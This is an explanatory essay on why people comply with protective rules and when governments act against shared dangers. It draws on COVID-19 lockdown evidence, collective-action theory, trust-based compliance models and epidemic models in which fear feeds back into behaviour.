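# Public compliance and government action against global catastrophic risks

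## Shared dangers, individual choices and the state

Protection against a danger to a whole population depends partly on what people choose to do and partly on what governments require. Researchers study why people follow protective rules, when and why governments make them, and how public behavior and government action affect each other. Most of the recent evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, especially the spring of 2020, when governments across the world ordered people to stay at home.

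In Britain many people began staying at home before they were told to. Santana, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *First report (8th April 2020)*, tracked about 250,000 phone users and found that movement began falling around the first weekend of March, a few days before the first restrictions. The fall was small until the government issued advice. A summary from the same Covid-19 UK Mobility Project puts it at about 10% in early March, 50% after the mid-March advice to work from home and travel less, and 70% once the lockdown began on 24 March. These are quick analyses without independent peer review, and their timing is approximate because each value covers eight days. A poll also suggests that people acted early. Half of UK residents were avoiding leaving home just before the lockdown order, up from 23% a week earlier, as the magazine Holyrood reported in *Poll finds only one in two UK residents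 were avoiding leaving their house before lockdown*. In the United States early caution seems to have mattered more. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, attribute only 7 percentage points of a 60-point fall in visits to businesses to legal orders.

Governments then went well beyond advice. The British order made it a crime for people to meet one another, or to leave home except for specified reasons. *Coronavirus*, a House of Commons report of October 2021, found no equivalent to these restrictions, even in wartime. Many experts had thought the public would not put up with such rules for long, and the report concluded that the experts were wrong.

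People's behaviour mattered because it affected the reproduction number, or R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. *Fear of Infection and the Common Good*, a study of the first Italian lockdown, puts R in Italy above 2.5 between mid-February and early March 2020. At 2.5, 100 infected people infect 250 others, who infect 625, and the fifth round of infection reaches nearly 9,800. At 0.8, the fifth round has only about 33 cases. If infections rise and fall in proportion to contacts, which is a simplification, people have to cut their contacts by 60% to bring R from 2.5 down to 1. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told a parliamentary committee in November 2020 that R "would have shot right up" if people had not massively reduced their contacts. But the 60% is an average across the population,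 and one person who ignores it barely changes that average.

### The problem in numbers

Suppose a hundred people live in a village during an epidemic. Wearing a mask costs the wearer £10 in discomfort and trouble. Each mask lowers the village's expected losses from illness by £50, shared equally, so each resident, including the wearer, gains 50p. These figures are invented, and the example only requires that wearing a mask cost more than the wearer's share of the benefit and less than the village's total benefit.

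| Other residents who wear masks | Result for a resident who wears one | Result for a resident who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£9.50 | £0 |
| 50 | £15.50 | £25 |
| 99 | £40 | £49.50 |

Whatever the others do, a resident who considers only his own gain is £9.50 better off without a mask. If everyone reasons this way, each resident ends up with nothing, when each could have had £40 if all had worn masks. This is a collective-action problem, in which each actor does better by not contributing, but all do worse if nobody contributes. A resident who collects £49.50 by going without a mask while his 99 neighbours wear theirs is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without bearing the cost of producing it.

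Economists call low infection in the village a public good, because nobody can exclude a resident from it and one resident's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. An externality is an effect of someone's action on other people for which that person neither pays nor is paid. Going out with a cough has a negative externality, while each mask in the example has a positive one of £49.50, the part of its benefit that goes to the other 99 residents.

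Real cases differ from the table in at least two ways. One is that a mask may also protect its wearer. Suppose this extra protection is worth £12 to a resident at the height of the epidemic. Wearing the mask costs her £10, so she wears it out of self-interest, and the collective-action problem disappears, at least for her. Then infections fall to a third of their peak, and all the benefits fall in proportion. Her own protection is now worth only about £4, so she stops wearing the mask. Her neighbours lose about £16.50 of protection as a result, so the village gives up more than £20 of protection to spare her £10 of inconvenience. Fear for oneself can do a lot to make people take precautions in an epidemic, but this reasoning suggests that they tend to stop too early.

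Someone already infected may have no self-interested reason to isolate. Staying indoors for a week does not cure her and may cost her the week's wages, and the whole benefit goes to the people she would otherwise have infected. Only concern for them, or outside pressure or payment, gives her a reason to isolate.

The other departure is that people care what their neighbours do. A conditional cooperator is someone who contributes if enough others do. Suppose each villager who goes without a mask feels shame equivalent to losing £12, but only when more than half of the others wear one. With 80 wearers around him, a villager would save £9.50 by going without but lose £12 in shame, so he keeps his mask on. With 20 wearers he feels no shame and leaves it at home. The same village can therefore settle at nearly full masking or at none, and the outcome may depend on what residents believe about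 each other at the start. The Italian study of lockdown violations, by contrast, uses the standard economic assumption that people act to satisfy their own wants, which is closer to the table. How well either account describes real people is an empirical question.

### Caution, compliance and political pressure

A member of the public can respond to a shared danger in three ways, and arguments about COVID-19 often run them together.

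Voluntary caution is protective behaviour that people adopt without being ordered to, usually because they fear for themselves or others. Compliance is doing what an authority asks or orders, whether out of agreement, habit, trust or fear of a fine. Political pressure is an attempt to change what the state does by voting, protesting, petitioning or complaining to a representative.

The British dates show how hard it is to tell caution from compliance by behaviour alone. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, the government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Suppose phone data show a healthy office worker at home on 10, 18 and 30 March. On 10 March she was being cautious. On 18 March she may have been following the advice, or she may have stayed home out of the same fear as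 before, regardless of the advice. By 30 March the law was another possible reason.

American states varied more. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* reports that California ordered a lockdown on 19 March 2020, Utah only asked for one (though Salt Lake City made it compulsory) and Arkansas did neither. Researchers can use this variation to compare people under an order with people under none. But the same paper points out that households may take a lockdown as a signal of how serious the outbreak is, whether or not anyone enforces it. An order can then increase caution as well as compliance, and a comparison of places will attribute both effects to the law. An order may also make people less willing to act of their own accord, an effect called crowding out, which penalties and payments can cause too. For example, someone who had been careful out of consideration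 for others may start doing only the legal minimum.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that confusion between advice and law undermined trust and compliance, and in some cases made police enforcement practically impossible or legally uncertain.

Political pressure can push a government towards stricter rules or away from them. In October 2020 the mayor of Greater Manchester, Andy Burnham, spent ten days resisting the restrictions that ministers proposed for his area before the government imposed them anyway. *Coronavirus* treats the dispute as a sign that an earlier national consensus behind the rules had begun to erode. Such pressure has its own collective-action problem, since one letter or vote seldom decides anything and citizens who don't take part still live under the resulting policy. In a pandemic people can also protect themselves and others directly, for example by wearing masks, but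 pressing the state to act is most of what an ordinary person can do about nuclear war.

State action covers everything a government does about a danger: advice, orders, penalties, payments, preparation and agreements with other states. The state and the public each affect what the other has to do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that control of the virus depended on people understanding the risk and acting on it. It also judged that earlier restrictions, imposed while cases were fewer, might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The second judgement is less certain than the first because it concerns events that did not happen.

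### The same problem among states

Countries can face the same problem as the villagers. A government that reports a new outbreak at once may suffer travel bans and lost trade, while much of the benefit of the warning goes to other countries, so it has a reason to wait. A state can fine people who free-ride or pay people who isolate, but no authority has that power over states, which are bound mainly by what they have agreed to.

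*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey written in 2019, found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately. The institutions often have no clear means of enforcement and have largely failed to address the underlying collective-action problem. Oversight differed widely between the two weapons treaties that the survey compared. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had around 500 staff, a yearly budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no way to verify that members complied, after attempts to negotiate a verification system failed in the early 2000s.

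Some shared dangers are easier for states to handle than others. Rhodes and Kemp think that cooperation on detecting asteroids and preparing to deflect them works fairly well, although they worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. The cooperation probably works because one rich country can run a good survey of the sky alone and would want to do so for its own sake. Similarly, one laboratory that develops a successful vaccine can in principle serve everybody. Eradicating a disease depends on every country, because any one that lets it persist can undo the work of the rest. Masks in the village lie somewhere between, since each adds a little protection. Calling a danger a collective-action problem is therefore not very informative unless one also asks how many actors have to contribute and what happens when one of them does not.

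Poor cooperation within a country can also undermine cooperation between countries, and vice versa. A government may sign an agreement that its citizens or companies will not carry out, and a population that follows every rule can still face a new wave of infection from abroad.

### How large COVID-19 was

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of disaster on a world scale. Rhodes and Kemp use a common threshold, counting any risk that could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population. They define an existential risk as one that could plausibly lead to human extinction or drastically and permanently limit what societies can achieve. Their list of hazards includes nuclear war, climate change, AI, asteroids, super-volcanoes, attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, pandemics (grouped with biological and chemical warfare), and risks as yet unknown.

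COVID-19 fell far short of the 10% threshold. The best measure of its toll is excess mortality, meaning deaths beyond the number expected under normal conditions. This includes deaths that no doctor attributed to the virus and deaths from disrupted health care. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with an uncertainty range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths in the same period. The estimate depends heavily on modelling because only 100 countries had monthly national death counts. India accounts for 4.74 million of the total, with a plausible range of 3.31 to 6.45 million.

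An error of that size does not affect the comparison. The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2020, so 10% would be 780 million deaths, about fifty times the estimated toll. COVID-19 killed roughly one person in 500 over the two years. In Peru, Msemburi and colleagues estimate that nearly twice as many people died as expected. Even there, the loss was far below a tenth of the population, because only one or two people in a hundred would ordinarily die in two years.

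The evidence from COVID-19 thus comes from a smaller disaster, and it is unclear whether lockdowns would be easier or harder to sustain in a larger one. A disease that killed one person in ten would frighten people far more, and if fear drives caution, they would presumably stay at home sooner and for longer. But lockdowns in 2020 relied on nurses, lorry drivers, power-station staff and police who went on working. If a tenth of the population were dying, some of these workers might stay at home too, and a government could be unable to feed the people it had told to stay indoors. This did not happen on a national scale during COVID-19, so evidence from the pandemic cannot show at what point more fear stops helping.

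The research centers on three questions. The first is what makes people comply, and how much apparent compliance is caution they would have exercised anyway. The second is what makes states act, and why so many acted late. The third is whether the answers hold for other catastrophes, where a few governments or companies may have to comply instead of millions of households.

One optimistic view of global catastrophic risks relies on what a proponent named the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, in which people and governments prepare little but respond forcefully once danger is plainly near. Britain in March 2020 fits that description fairly well, but its people and government had weeks of rising case numbers in which to react, whereas a nuclear exchange might allow only minutes. Britain could also correct its late start, and the resulting harm was terrible but limited.

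## Why large groups need a state and why a state needs consent

The villagers with their £10 masks face what psychologists and economists call a social dilemma. Their situation meets both conditions of the usual definition, which comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Each person does better by acting in their own interest, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act that way than if all cooperate.

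Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* that some collective-action problems do not fit this definition exactly. A negotiator at a climate summit, for example, acts for other people, some of them not yet born, and has to reach agreement with other negotiators before anyone at home changes what they do. Sometimes a few defectors are enough to make everyone else defect. Jagers and colleagues argue that all these problems, like Dawes's dilemmas, can be solved only if at least some actors go against their own short-term interest or that of the people they represent.

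### Group size

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not contribute to a common goal unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward for contributing. This holds even if every member would gain from the goal and they all agree on how to reach it. Olson concluded, for example, that most labour unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive. Social scientists had previously taken it for granted that people with a common interest would act together to further it.

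The village figures show why size matters. A mask costs its wearer £10 and is worth £50 to the group as a whole. In a household of four that meets nobody else, the wearer's own share of the benefit is £12.50, so she wears it. In a group of five she breaks even, and in any larger group she loses. In a town of 10,000 her share is half a penny. (This assumes that the total benefit of a mask stays the same as the group grows, which is reasonable if townspeople have no more close contacts than villagers do.)

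Olson thought that small groups would manage some voluntary action, but usually less than would be best for the group. Suppose a better mask costs the same woman another £10 and is worth another £30 to her household of four. Her share of that benefit is £7.50, so she doesn't buy it, although the household would gain £20 overall. He also noticed that in small groups the members with the most at stake tend to bear more than their share of the cost, while the others benefit.

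He accepted that altruistic people might act for the common good, but he thought this usually made no practical difference. The work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics, is evidence against that view, at least for small communities. She showed that people who share a fishing ground or an irrigation system can make and enforce their own rules without a government. Neighbours can see when a farmer takes too much water, and he will need their help next year. Ostrom explained this cooperation mainly by trust, reciprocity and reputation. When many people cooperate at the start, more of them come to believe they should return favours, and a reputation for reliability becomes worth having. Cooperation can also decline, because people who expect others to cheat have a reason to cheat too.

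Most people seem to be conditional cooperators, and Olson's prediction that nobody will contribute is too bleak. But much of the evidence for this comes from laboratory games and studies of single communities, and what works in small groups may not work among millions of strangers.

### What changes as the problem grows

Jagers and colleagues explain why cooperation in small groups may not carry over to large ones. They describe four characteristics of large problems, each of which weakens what holds a small group together.

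In a large group, people are anonymous to each other, so they cannot exchange promises face to face or check whether others keep them. Each person's contribution is also so small that it can easily feel as if it doesn't count. Large groups usually have to act through representatives, who may serve their own interests instead of the group's.

When a problem spans a large area, it involves people who differ in wealth, power, culture and religion, which makes it harder for them to trust each other or agree on what is fair. Jagers and colleagues give the example of a powerful polluter upstream on a river that crosses a border. The polluter gains little from cleaning up, and the people downstream cannot force it to.

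People who live far enough apart in time cannot reciprocate. Some greenhouse gases warm the planet for several hundred years, and nobody alive in 2300 can reward or punish the people who emit them today. Distant harm, whether in time or space, also tends to arouse weaker emotions, so people who know about it may still not act.

Complexity makes the problem hard to see. Inshore fishermen can see for themselves that they are catching too much, but people need a large body of science to learn that the atmosphere holds too much carbon dioxide, and they have to trust the institutions that supply it. Uncertainty gives them a reason to wait, especially if someone promises a future technical solution.

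Jagers and colleagues conclude from this that the larger the problem, the less likely people are to solve it spontaneously and the more likely they are to need a third party, someone outside the group who can change its behaviour. The third party is usually a state, but it can be a city government, a trade association or a social movement. It can monitor people, inform them, tax or subsidise them, or remove rules that get in the way. Jagers and colleagues do not expect information campaigns to achieve much alone, and they think even strongly held values will rarely change behaviour without a third party's help.

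This argument is theoretical, and its proponents did not test it. The claim that cooperation gets harder with scale is persuasive, but a third party can solve the problem only if one exists that is able and willing to help. Jagers and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties here. First, setting up and maintaining a third party is also a collective-action problem, because an honest tax office or a good public health agency benefits everyone, including those who do nothing to support it. Second, some states make matters worse because the people who control them treat them as a source of private wealth.

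The British phone data also fit the argument imperfectly. Movement began to fall before the government advised anyone to stay at home, whereas the framework implies that tens of millions of strangers would take very little spontaneous action. People were probably protecting themselves, which they can do in an epidemic but can hardly do by cutting their own carbon emissions.

Dangers can be large in some of these ways and small in others. Jagers and colleagues contrast plastic in the sea, which involves many actors but little complexity or delay, with climate change, which is large on all four counts. COVID-19 involved nearly everyone in every country, but the delay between a careless act and its consequences was only weeks. Nuclear war would be a far greater catastrophe, yet only a few governments control the weapons, so Olson's partial exception for small groups could apply to them. That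 matters because states have no government above them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can reduce uncertainty about the science but cannot enforce anything. The World Trade Organization has a system of sanctions, but it works better against some countries than others, depending on their economic power.

### Trust in both directions

Harring, Jagers and Löfgren (2021), in *COVID-19*, used this framework to explain why some governments imposed and enforced harsh rules while others relied on recommendations. They attribute the difference to trust. Citizens have to believe that official advice is correct, that following it serves their own interest or the common one, and that most other people will follow it too. The government has to trust that citizens will follow its advice. Harring and colleagues say a government in this position has "collective action capital", which gives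 it more policies to choose from.

Citizens can hold one belief that supports compliance and lack another. A commuter may accept that the scientists are right and still go out because she thinks everybody else is going out. A government that wrongly expects its citizens to tire of restrictions, as many British experts did, may withhold a measure that people would have accepted.

Sweden is the usual example of mutual trust between a state and its citizens. *Misinformation and de-contextualization*, a study of how foreign media reported on the country, says the prime minister had to explain in a speech that official recommendations were "not just loose tips". Swedish officials expected people to follow them without the threat of a penalty. The study also warns that accounts of the trusting Swede mix truth with national myth.

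It is less clear which policies high trust should lead to. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, reports that existing theory suggested trust makes strict containment rules easier to introduce. Yet Sweden, where trust was high, mostly asked people to use their judgement. Harring and colleagues' argument allows for both outcomes, since a government with more options may choose a strict or a mild one. But this also makes the argument hard to refute, because it would fit a trusting country whether or not that country imposed a lockdown.

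### Quasi-voluntary compliance

A state with the legal power to give orders still has to get people to obey them. Yong and Choy (2021), in *Noncompliance With Safety Guidelines as a Free-Riding Strategy*, argue that some penalties are necessary because not everyone is public-spirited and a large anonymous population makes free-riders hard to spot. They add that police surveillance is expensive at a time when the state needs its resources elsewhere. Reid-Henry and Geissinger (2023), in *Collective Action, COVID-19, and ‘Strategies of Engagement’*, similarly hold that in large crises generally, legal authority does not ensure compliance, and governments also have to win people over to the cause.

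States depend mostly on what the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019) defines this as obeying a legal requirement out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Paying taxes is the standard case. When a government only asks, as when it seeks volunteers for the army, Levi uses the term contingent consent. A British office worker who stayed at home on 18 March 2020 because the government had advised it was giving something like contingent consent. If she was still at home on 30 March for the same reason, her compliance had become quasi-voluntary, because by then the law required it. Neither term would apply if she had stayed at home only because she was afraid of the virus.

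Levi thinks people judge a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, follows procedures that are fair by local standards, and shows that it can and will punish free-riders. The threat of punishment supports willing obedience because a conditional cooperator pays her taxes as long as others pay theirs, and she cannot check on millions of strangers. The threat reassures her that they will pay, even if she would never need it herself.

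A trustworthy government may still lack legitimacy, which Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, define as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern. They expect legitimacy to increase quasi-voluntary compliance with taxes and military enlistment. In her later work Levi treats trustworthiness as at best a necessary condition for legitimacy. She cites the United States under Donald Trump and Britain after the Brexit vote, where the government still worked fairly well by objective standards but many citizens doubted its legitimacy. In a pandemic, a government might therefore run a competent and fair programme and still meet resistance from people who do not accept its right to make the decision.

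Quasi-voluntary compliance is also hard to observe. People often comply for several reasons at once, as *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (2025) notes, and the main one is hard to identify.

### A model of trust and compliance

The economists Timothy Besley and Sacha Dray have turned these ideas into a formula. In the model of Besley and Dray (2022), in *Trust as state capacity*, the government knows whether a policy such as a lockdown is needed, and citizens do not. If it is needed, it brings each person a benefit of Δ. If it isn't, each person loses δ. For a citizen who puts the probability that it is needed at x:

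expected benefit = xΔ − (1 − x)δ

Complying has a cost, which differs from person to person. Costs run evenly from zero, perhaps for someone who already works from home, up to E, perhaps for someone who would lose a business. Anyone who does not comply can expect a penalty. A citizen therefore complies if her cost is no greater than the expected benefit and the penalty added together. Since costs run evenly up to E, this gives:

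share who comply = (expected benefit + penalty) / E

The share cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%. For illustration, suppose Δ = 8, δ = 4 and E = 10. These numbers do not come from data.

| Belief that the policy is needed (x) | Expected benefit | Share who comply with no penalty | Share who comply with a penalty of 1 | Penalty needed for 78% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 68% | 78% | 1 |
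| 0.7 | 4.4 | 44% | 54% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 30% | 5.8 |

When citizens are 90% sure that the policy is needed, 68% would comply without any penalty and another 10% comply only because of it, for a total of 78%. If they are only 50% sure, total compliance drops to 30%, and the government has to raise the penalty from 1 to 5.8 to bring it back to 78%.

Besley and Dray assume that people consider the benefit to the whole population when deciding whether to comply. Olson would have objected that this benefit should not enter one person's decision, because her compliance hardly affects it. Citizens in Besley and Dray's model want to help with a policy they believe is worthwhile, perhaps because they think of themselves as good citizens or want others to think so. The model takes this willingness to help as given and shows how doubt about the government reduces it. It therefore doesn't explain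 how people overcome the temptation to free-ride.

Trust affects compliance through the belief x. In the model, a trustworthy government imposes the policy only when it is needed. An untrustworthy one also pursues private gain, so it often gets the decision wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 400 of every 1,000 alarms call for the policy, and that an untrustworthy government imposes it in 60% of those cases and in 40% of the others. That makes 240 justified orders and 240 unjustified ones. A citizen certain that her government is untrustworthy will therefore believe that an order has a 50% chance of being needed. One who thinks there is an 83% chance that the government is trustworthy would expect about 373 justified orders and 41 unjustified ones, so she will put the chance at 90%. These values of x are in the top and bottom rows of the table.

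Distrust can also stop a good government from acting. Suppose the policy costs 2 per person to introduce, and count both the cost of complying and the penalties as losses. With a penalty of 1, a needed policy leaves people better off by about 1 each when belief is 0.9, but worse off by 0.75 each when belief is 0.5, because too few comply to justify the expense. A well-meaning government that foresees this will do nothing, even though it knows the danger is real.

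Besley and Dray also find that the best penalty is either zero or high enough to make everyone comply. A moderate penalty hurts the many people who pay it and still achieves only partial compliance. Zero is better when trust is high. This can hold only loosely in practice, because some people cannot comply however large the penalty, and a penalty big enough to make everyone else comply could ruin those who can't.

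### Besley and Dray's evidence

Besley and Dray looked for the link between trust and compliance in two sets of surveys. One combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Survey, which have used similar questions in more than 100 countries. Within a given country, people who had confidence in the government were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they would fight for their country and about 7 points more likely to accept higher taxes to prevent pollution. They were about 2 points less likely to think cheating on taxes could be justified. These comparisons adjust for age, education, income and other differences, but they rely on what people say they would do or approve of, and people can say these things without having to act on them.

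Something else might make people both trusting and obedient, so Besley and Dray used differences between generations to try to isolate the effect of trust. Generations that put more weight on personal freedom and equality tend to have less confidence in government, and the method requires that these values affect compliance only through that confidence. This seems doubtful, because people who prize personal freedom may be reluctant to go to war under any government. The results are also hard to believe. By this method, confidence in government reduces acceptance of tax cheating by 40 percentage points, but only about 9% of respondents accept it, so the estimate probably reflects more than trust.

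More than 26,000 members of long-running British cohort studies rated their own compliance with social distancing from 0 to 10 in May 2020, early 2021 or both. About half gave themselves a 10. Those who rated their trust in the government at 5 or more out of 10 were 2 percentage points more likely to do so. When Besley and Dray compared the same people's answers at the two dates, the difference was 3.6 points. They also found that people who trusted the government were about 3 points more likely to be willing to be vaccinated and 6.5 points more likely to have downloaded the National Health Service's contact-tracing app.

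Following the same people over time rules out fixed differences in personality as an explanation, but a change in someone's life could have affected both trust and behaviour. Self-ratings are also a weak measure of compliance. In a Danish study, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Trust hardly makes us careless and complacent in crisis situations*, people who trusted others rated themselves as slightly less compliant, but their activity diaries showed no clear difference. Taken at face value, the British effects are real but small. Nearly half of the trusting respondents said they did not fully comply, so most of the variation must have other causes.

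Besley and Dray also compared countries' policies, using a database of COVID-19 measures in Europe and the United States. Countries with more trust made more use of measures that relied on voluntary compliance. Denmark and Sweden had high trust and many voluntary measures, while Italy and many countries in eastern Europe had little trust and few such measures. The paper rightly calls this pattern illustrative at best. Italy also had Europe's first large outbreak, which could explain its strict orders regardless of trust in government. The summary of the journal version, *Trust and state effectiveness* (Besley and Dray, 2024), mentions only the values surveys and the British data as evidence.

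### What the model leaves out

Citizens in the model learn about the danger only from the government's decision. Besley and Dray say that a richer model could include media reports and independent experts, and in a pandemic these would matter a lot. Suppose news from foreign hospitals has already convinced people that there is an 80% chance that a lockdown is needed, instead of the 40% in the earlier example. An order from a completely untrustworthy government now gets 73% compliance instead of 30%, and one from the more trusted government gets 88%. The gap between them shrinks from 48 points to about 15.

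If this is right, trust in government matters most when people cannot judge a danger for themselves. In March 2020, the British public could see what COVID-19 was doing in Italy. They would know much less about the danger if scientists warned of a pathogen that had not yet escaped from a laboratory, so evidence from COVID-19 may understate how much trust would matter in that case.

Independent information can also be false. Yong and Choy describe people who think that COVID-19 is a hoax and regard their own disobedience as heroic. These people are not free-riding, since they don't believe there is a benefit to enjoy. In the formula, their x is close to zero and their expected benefit is negative, so only a heavy penalty would make them comply, and it might confirm their suspicions. The formula can't represent that reaction because it treats penalties and belief as separate quantities that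 add up. It also doesn't account for crowding out.

Besley and Dray's model also leaves out conditional cooperation. In the model, people's choices do not depend on what their neighbours do, whereas Harring and colleagues argue that citizens will comply only if they believe that most others will follow the advice. If choices did depend on neighbours, a small loss of trust could cause a much larger fall in compliance, because each person who stopped complying would give others a reason to stop.

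The model also treats trust as fixed, whereas real governments can lose it. *National health governance, science and the media*, a comparison of Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, reports that trust in government was fairly high in all three countries at the start of the pandemic, then fell strongly in Germany and the UK. *Political trust in the handling of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Denmark and Sweden, describes trust in politicians as responsive to recent performance and less stable than trust in other people.

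The model handles mistakes especially badly. In it, a trustworthy government never imposes an unnecessary policy, so citizens who learned of a single unnecessary lockdown would have to conclude that their government was untrustworthy. Real ministers must decide before they know how bad an outbreak will be, and an honest government that acts early will sometimes impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary. Whether people forgive this probably depends on how openly the government admitted its uncertainty beforehand. Often nobody finds out whether the government made the right decision. Besley and Dray expect we will never know whether many COVID-19 lockdowns came at the right time or were too severe.

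They call for a dynamic model in which trust and policy shape each other. Besley (2020), in *State capacity, reciprocity and the social contract*, had already built one for taxation. In that model, the share of civic-minded citizens grows or shrinks depending on how well they do compared with materialistic ones, and a strong civic culture supports both high voluntary tax payments and good public services. But civic culture presumably changes over years, while a government can lose the public's confidence within weeks during an epidemic.

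The largest omission, at least for a pandemic, is that people protect themselves whatever they think of the government. If staying at home is worth 3 to each person as protection against infection, then with a belief of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the share who stay at home rises from 30% to 60%. Half of the apparent compliance is then voluntary caution, which would continue if trust in the government collapsed. Trust may even reduce such caution. The comparison of Germany, Sweden and the UK raises the possibility that Swedes relied on their government and took less care themselves. It notes that movement fell less in Sweden than in other European cities early in the first wave.

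## How public caution and official rules affect each other during an epidemic

Fear of an infectious disease tends to rise and fall with the number of people it is killing. When deaths climb, people see fewer others, so infections slow and deaths eventually drop. People then go out more and infections pick up again. Official rules interrupt this cycle, but when they work, they also make people less afraid.

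Standard epidemic models divide a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died, and they assume that contacts stay constant. In these models, infections grow until so many people are immune that R drops below 1, and the epidemic then dies away after a single peak. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) found that deaths in many American states in the spring and summer of 2020 instead stayed high or fell much more slowly than they had risen, although most people had not yet caught the virus. Weitz and colleagues therefore built a model in which people cut their contacts when the death rate is high and resume them when it is low.

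### Caution and rules in one formula

A simple version of their model, with a term added for official rules, is:

R = 3m / (1 + 0.5d)

Here d is the number of daily deaths per million people, and m is the share of contacts that the rules allow. With no rules and no deaths, R is 3. The denominator represents voluntary caution. At two daily deaths per million, people give up half of the contacts the rules allow, and at four they give up two thirds. These numbers are illustrative.

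Suppose first that there are no rules, so m = 1. At two deaths a day per million people, R is 1.5 and deaths keep rising. At four, R is 1 and deaths stop rising. If deaths went higher, people would become more careful and push R below 1. If deaths fell, people would relax and R would rise above 1. Deaths therefore settle at four a day per million, or about 270 a day in a country of Britain's size.

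Now the government bans a third of all contacts, so m = 2/3. R drops at once from 1 to 0.67 and deaths begin to fall, but people become less careful as a result. By the time deaths are down to three a day per million, R is back up to 0.8. At two a day per million, R reaches 1 again and deaths stop falling.

| Share of contacts that rules leave open (m) | Daily deaths per million once R settles at 1 | Share of the open contacts that people give up by choice | Contacts that still take place |
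|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| Two thirds | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| Half | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| One third | 0 | 0% | 33% |

The ban has halved deaths, yet R is 1 both before the ban and a few months later. Total contacts are also the same, because the ban has partly replaced voluntary caution, and people now meet others whom they would previously have avoided out of fear.

This substitution differs from crowding out. In the formula, people take fewer precautions because the death rate is lower, but their willingness to take precautions at a given death rate doesn't change.

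Once the rules allow fewer than a third of normal contacts, R stays below 1 even if nobody is cautious, and deaths fall towards zero. If the government then lifts the rules while few people are immune, R returns to nearly 3, because with so few deaths hardly anyone is afraid.

### Immunity, overlap and the shape of the response

The formula assumes that few people are immune, which is reasonable at first. If 1% of infections are fatal, as Weitz and colleagues assume, four deaths a day per million people mean 400 new infections a day per million, and after 100 days only about 4% of people have had the disease. After a year, about 13% have had it, and the steady death rate has fallen from 4 to 3.2 a day per million.

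Over a longer period, the number of lives the rule saves depends on how people become immune. If a vaccine protects everyone after a year, about 1,300 people per million die without the rule and 680 with it. If no vaccine or treatment ever arrives and the rule eventually ends, the rule only postpones deaths. With or without it, infections continue until two thirds of people are immune, and about 6,700 per million die.

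*Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics* (Atkeson, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with a model of the American epidemic. Atkeson found that behaviour turns a short, very sharp epidemic into a long one, but reduces the eventual death toll only modestly at best. Without a vaccine or life-saving treatment, further public measures bring rapidly diminishing long-run benefits. But he estimated that early measures, combined with the rapid development of a vaccine or treatment, could have kept the American death toll nearly 300,000 below what he then projected.

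McAdams, Song and Zou (2022) are more pessimistic about mild measures. In their model, a policy that modestly reduces transmission has no long-run effect on society's welfare unless people benefit more from activity when others are active too. The worked example doesn't measure welfare, but in it a mild rule halves the death rate while it lasts, without reducing total contacts.

The halving depends on how sharply people respond to deaths. Weitz and colleagues also tried sharper responses, in which people hardly react to a low death rate but react strongly to a high one. If the 0.5d in the formula is squared, deaths settle at 2.8 without the rule and 2 with it. If it is raised to the fourth power, they settle at 2.4 without the rule and 2 with it. In that case the rule prevents only 16% of daily deaths, because the public's own reaction already keeps deaths close to 2.

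Another assumption is that the effects of rules and caution multiply, so that frightened people give up the same share of their remaining legal contacts however strict the rules are. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026), a review by specialists from epidemiology, physics, political science and other fields, explains why this assumption can fail. Two measures may remove the same contacts, which makes their combined effect smaller than multiplication implies. The effect can be larger if they remove different contacts or support each other, as when paid sick leave helps people keep to quarantine.

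The same nominal reduction in contacts can prevent no deaths or three quarters of them, depending on which contacts the government bans. If it bans only parties that frightened people would have skipped anyway, deaths settle at four a day per million, just as they would with no rule. If it bans only contacts that people would never have given up by choice, such as meetings their employers require, deaths settle at one. Multiplying the effect of the rule by the effect of public caution gives an estimate of two.

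### Delay and waves

The formula also assumes that people respond to infections instantly. But deaths appear in the news weeks after the infections that caused them, so people respond weeks late.

The table below shows the effect this delay can have when there are no rules. Infections multiply by R each round, and the table measures them by the daily deaths per million they will later cause. They start at 1, having tripled in each earlier round.

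| Round | No delay | People react one round late | People react two rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
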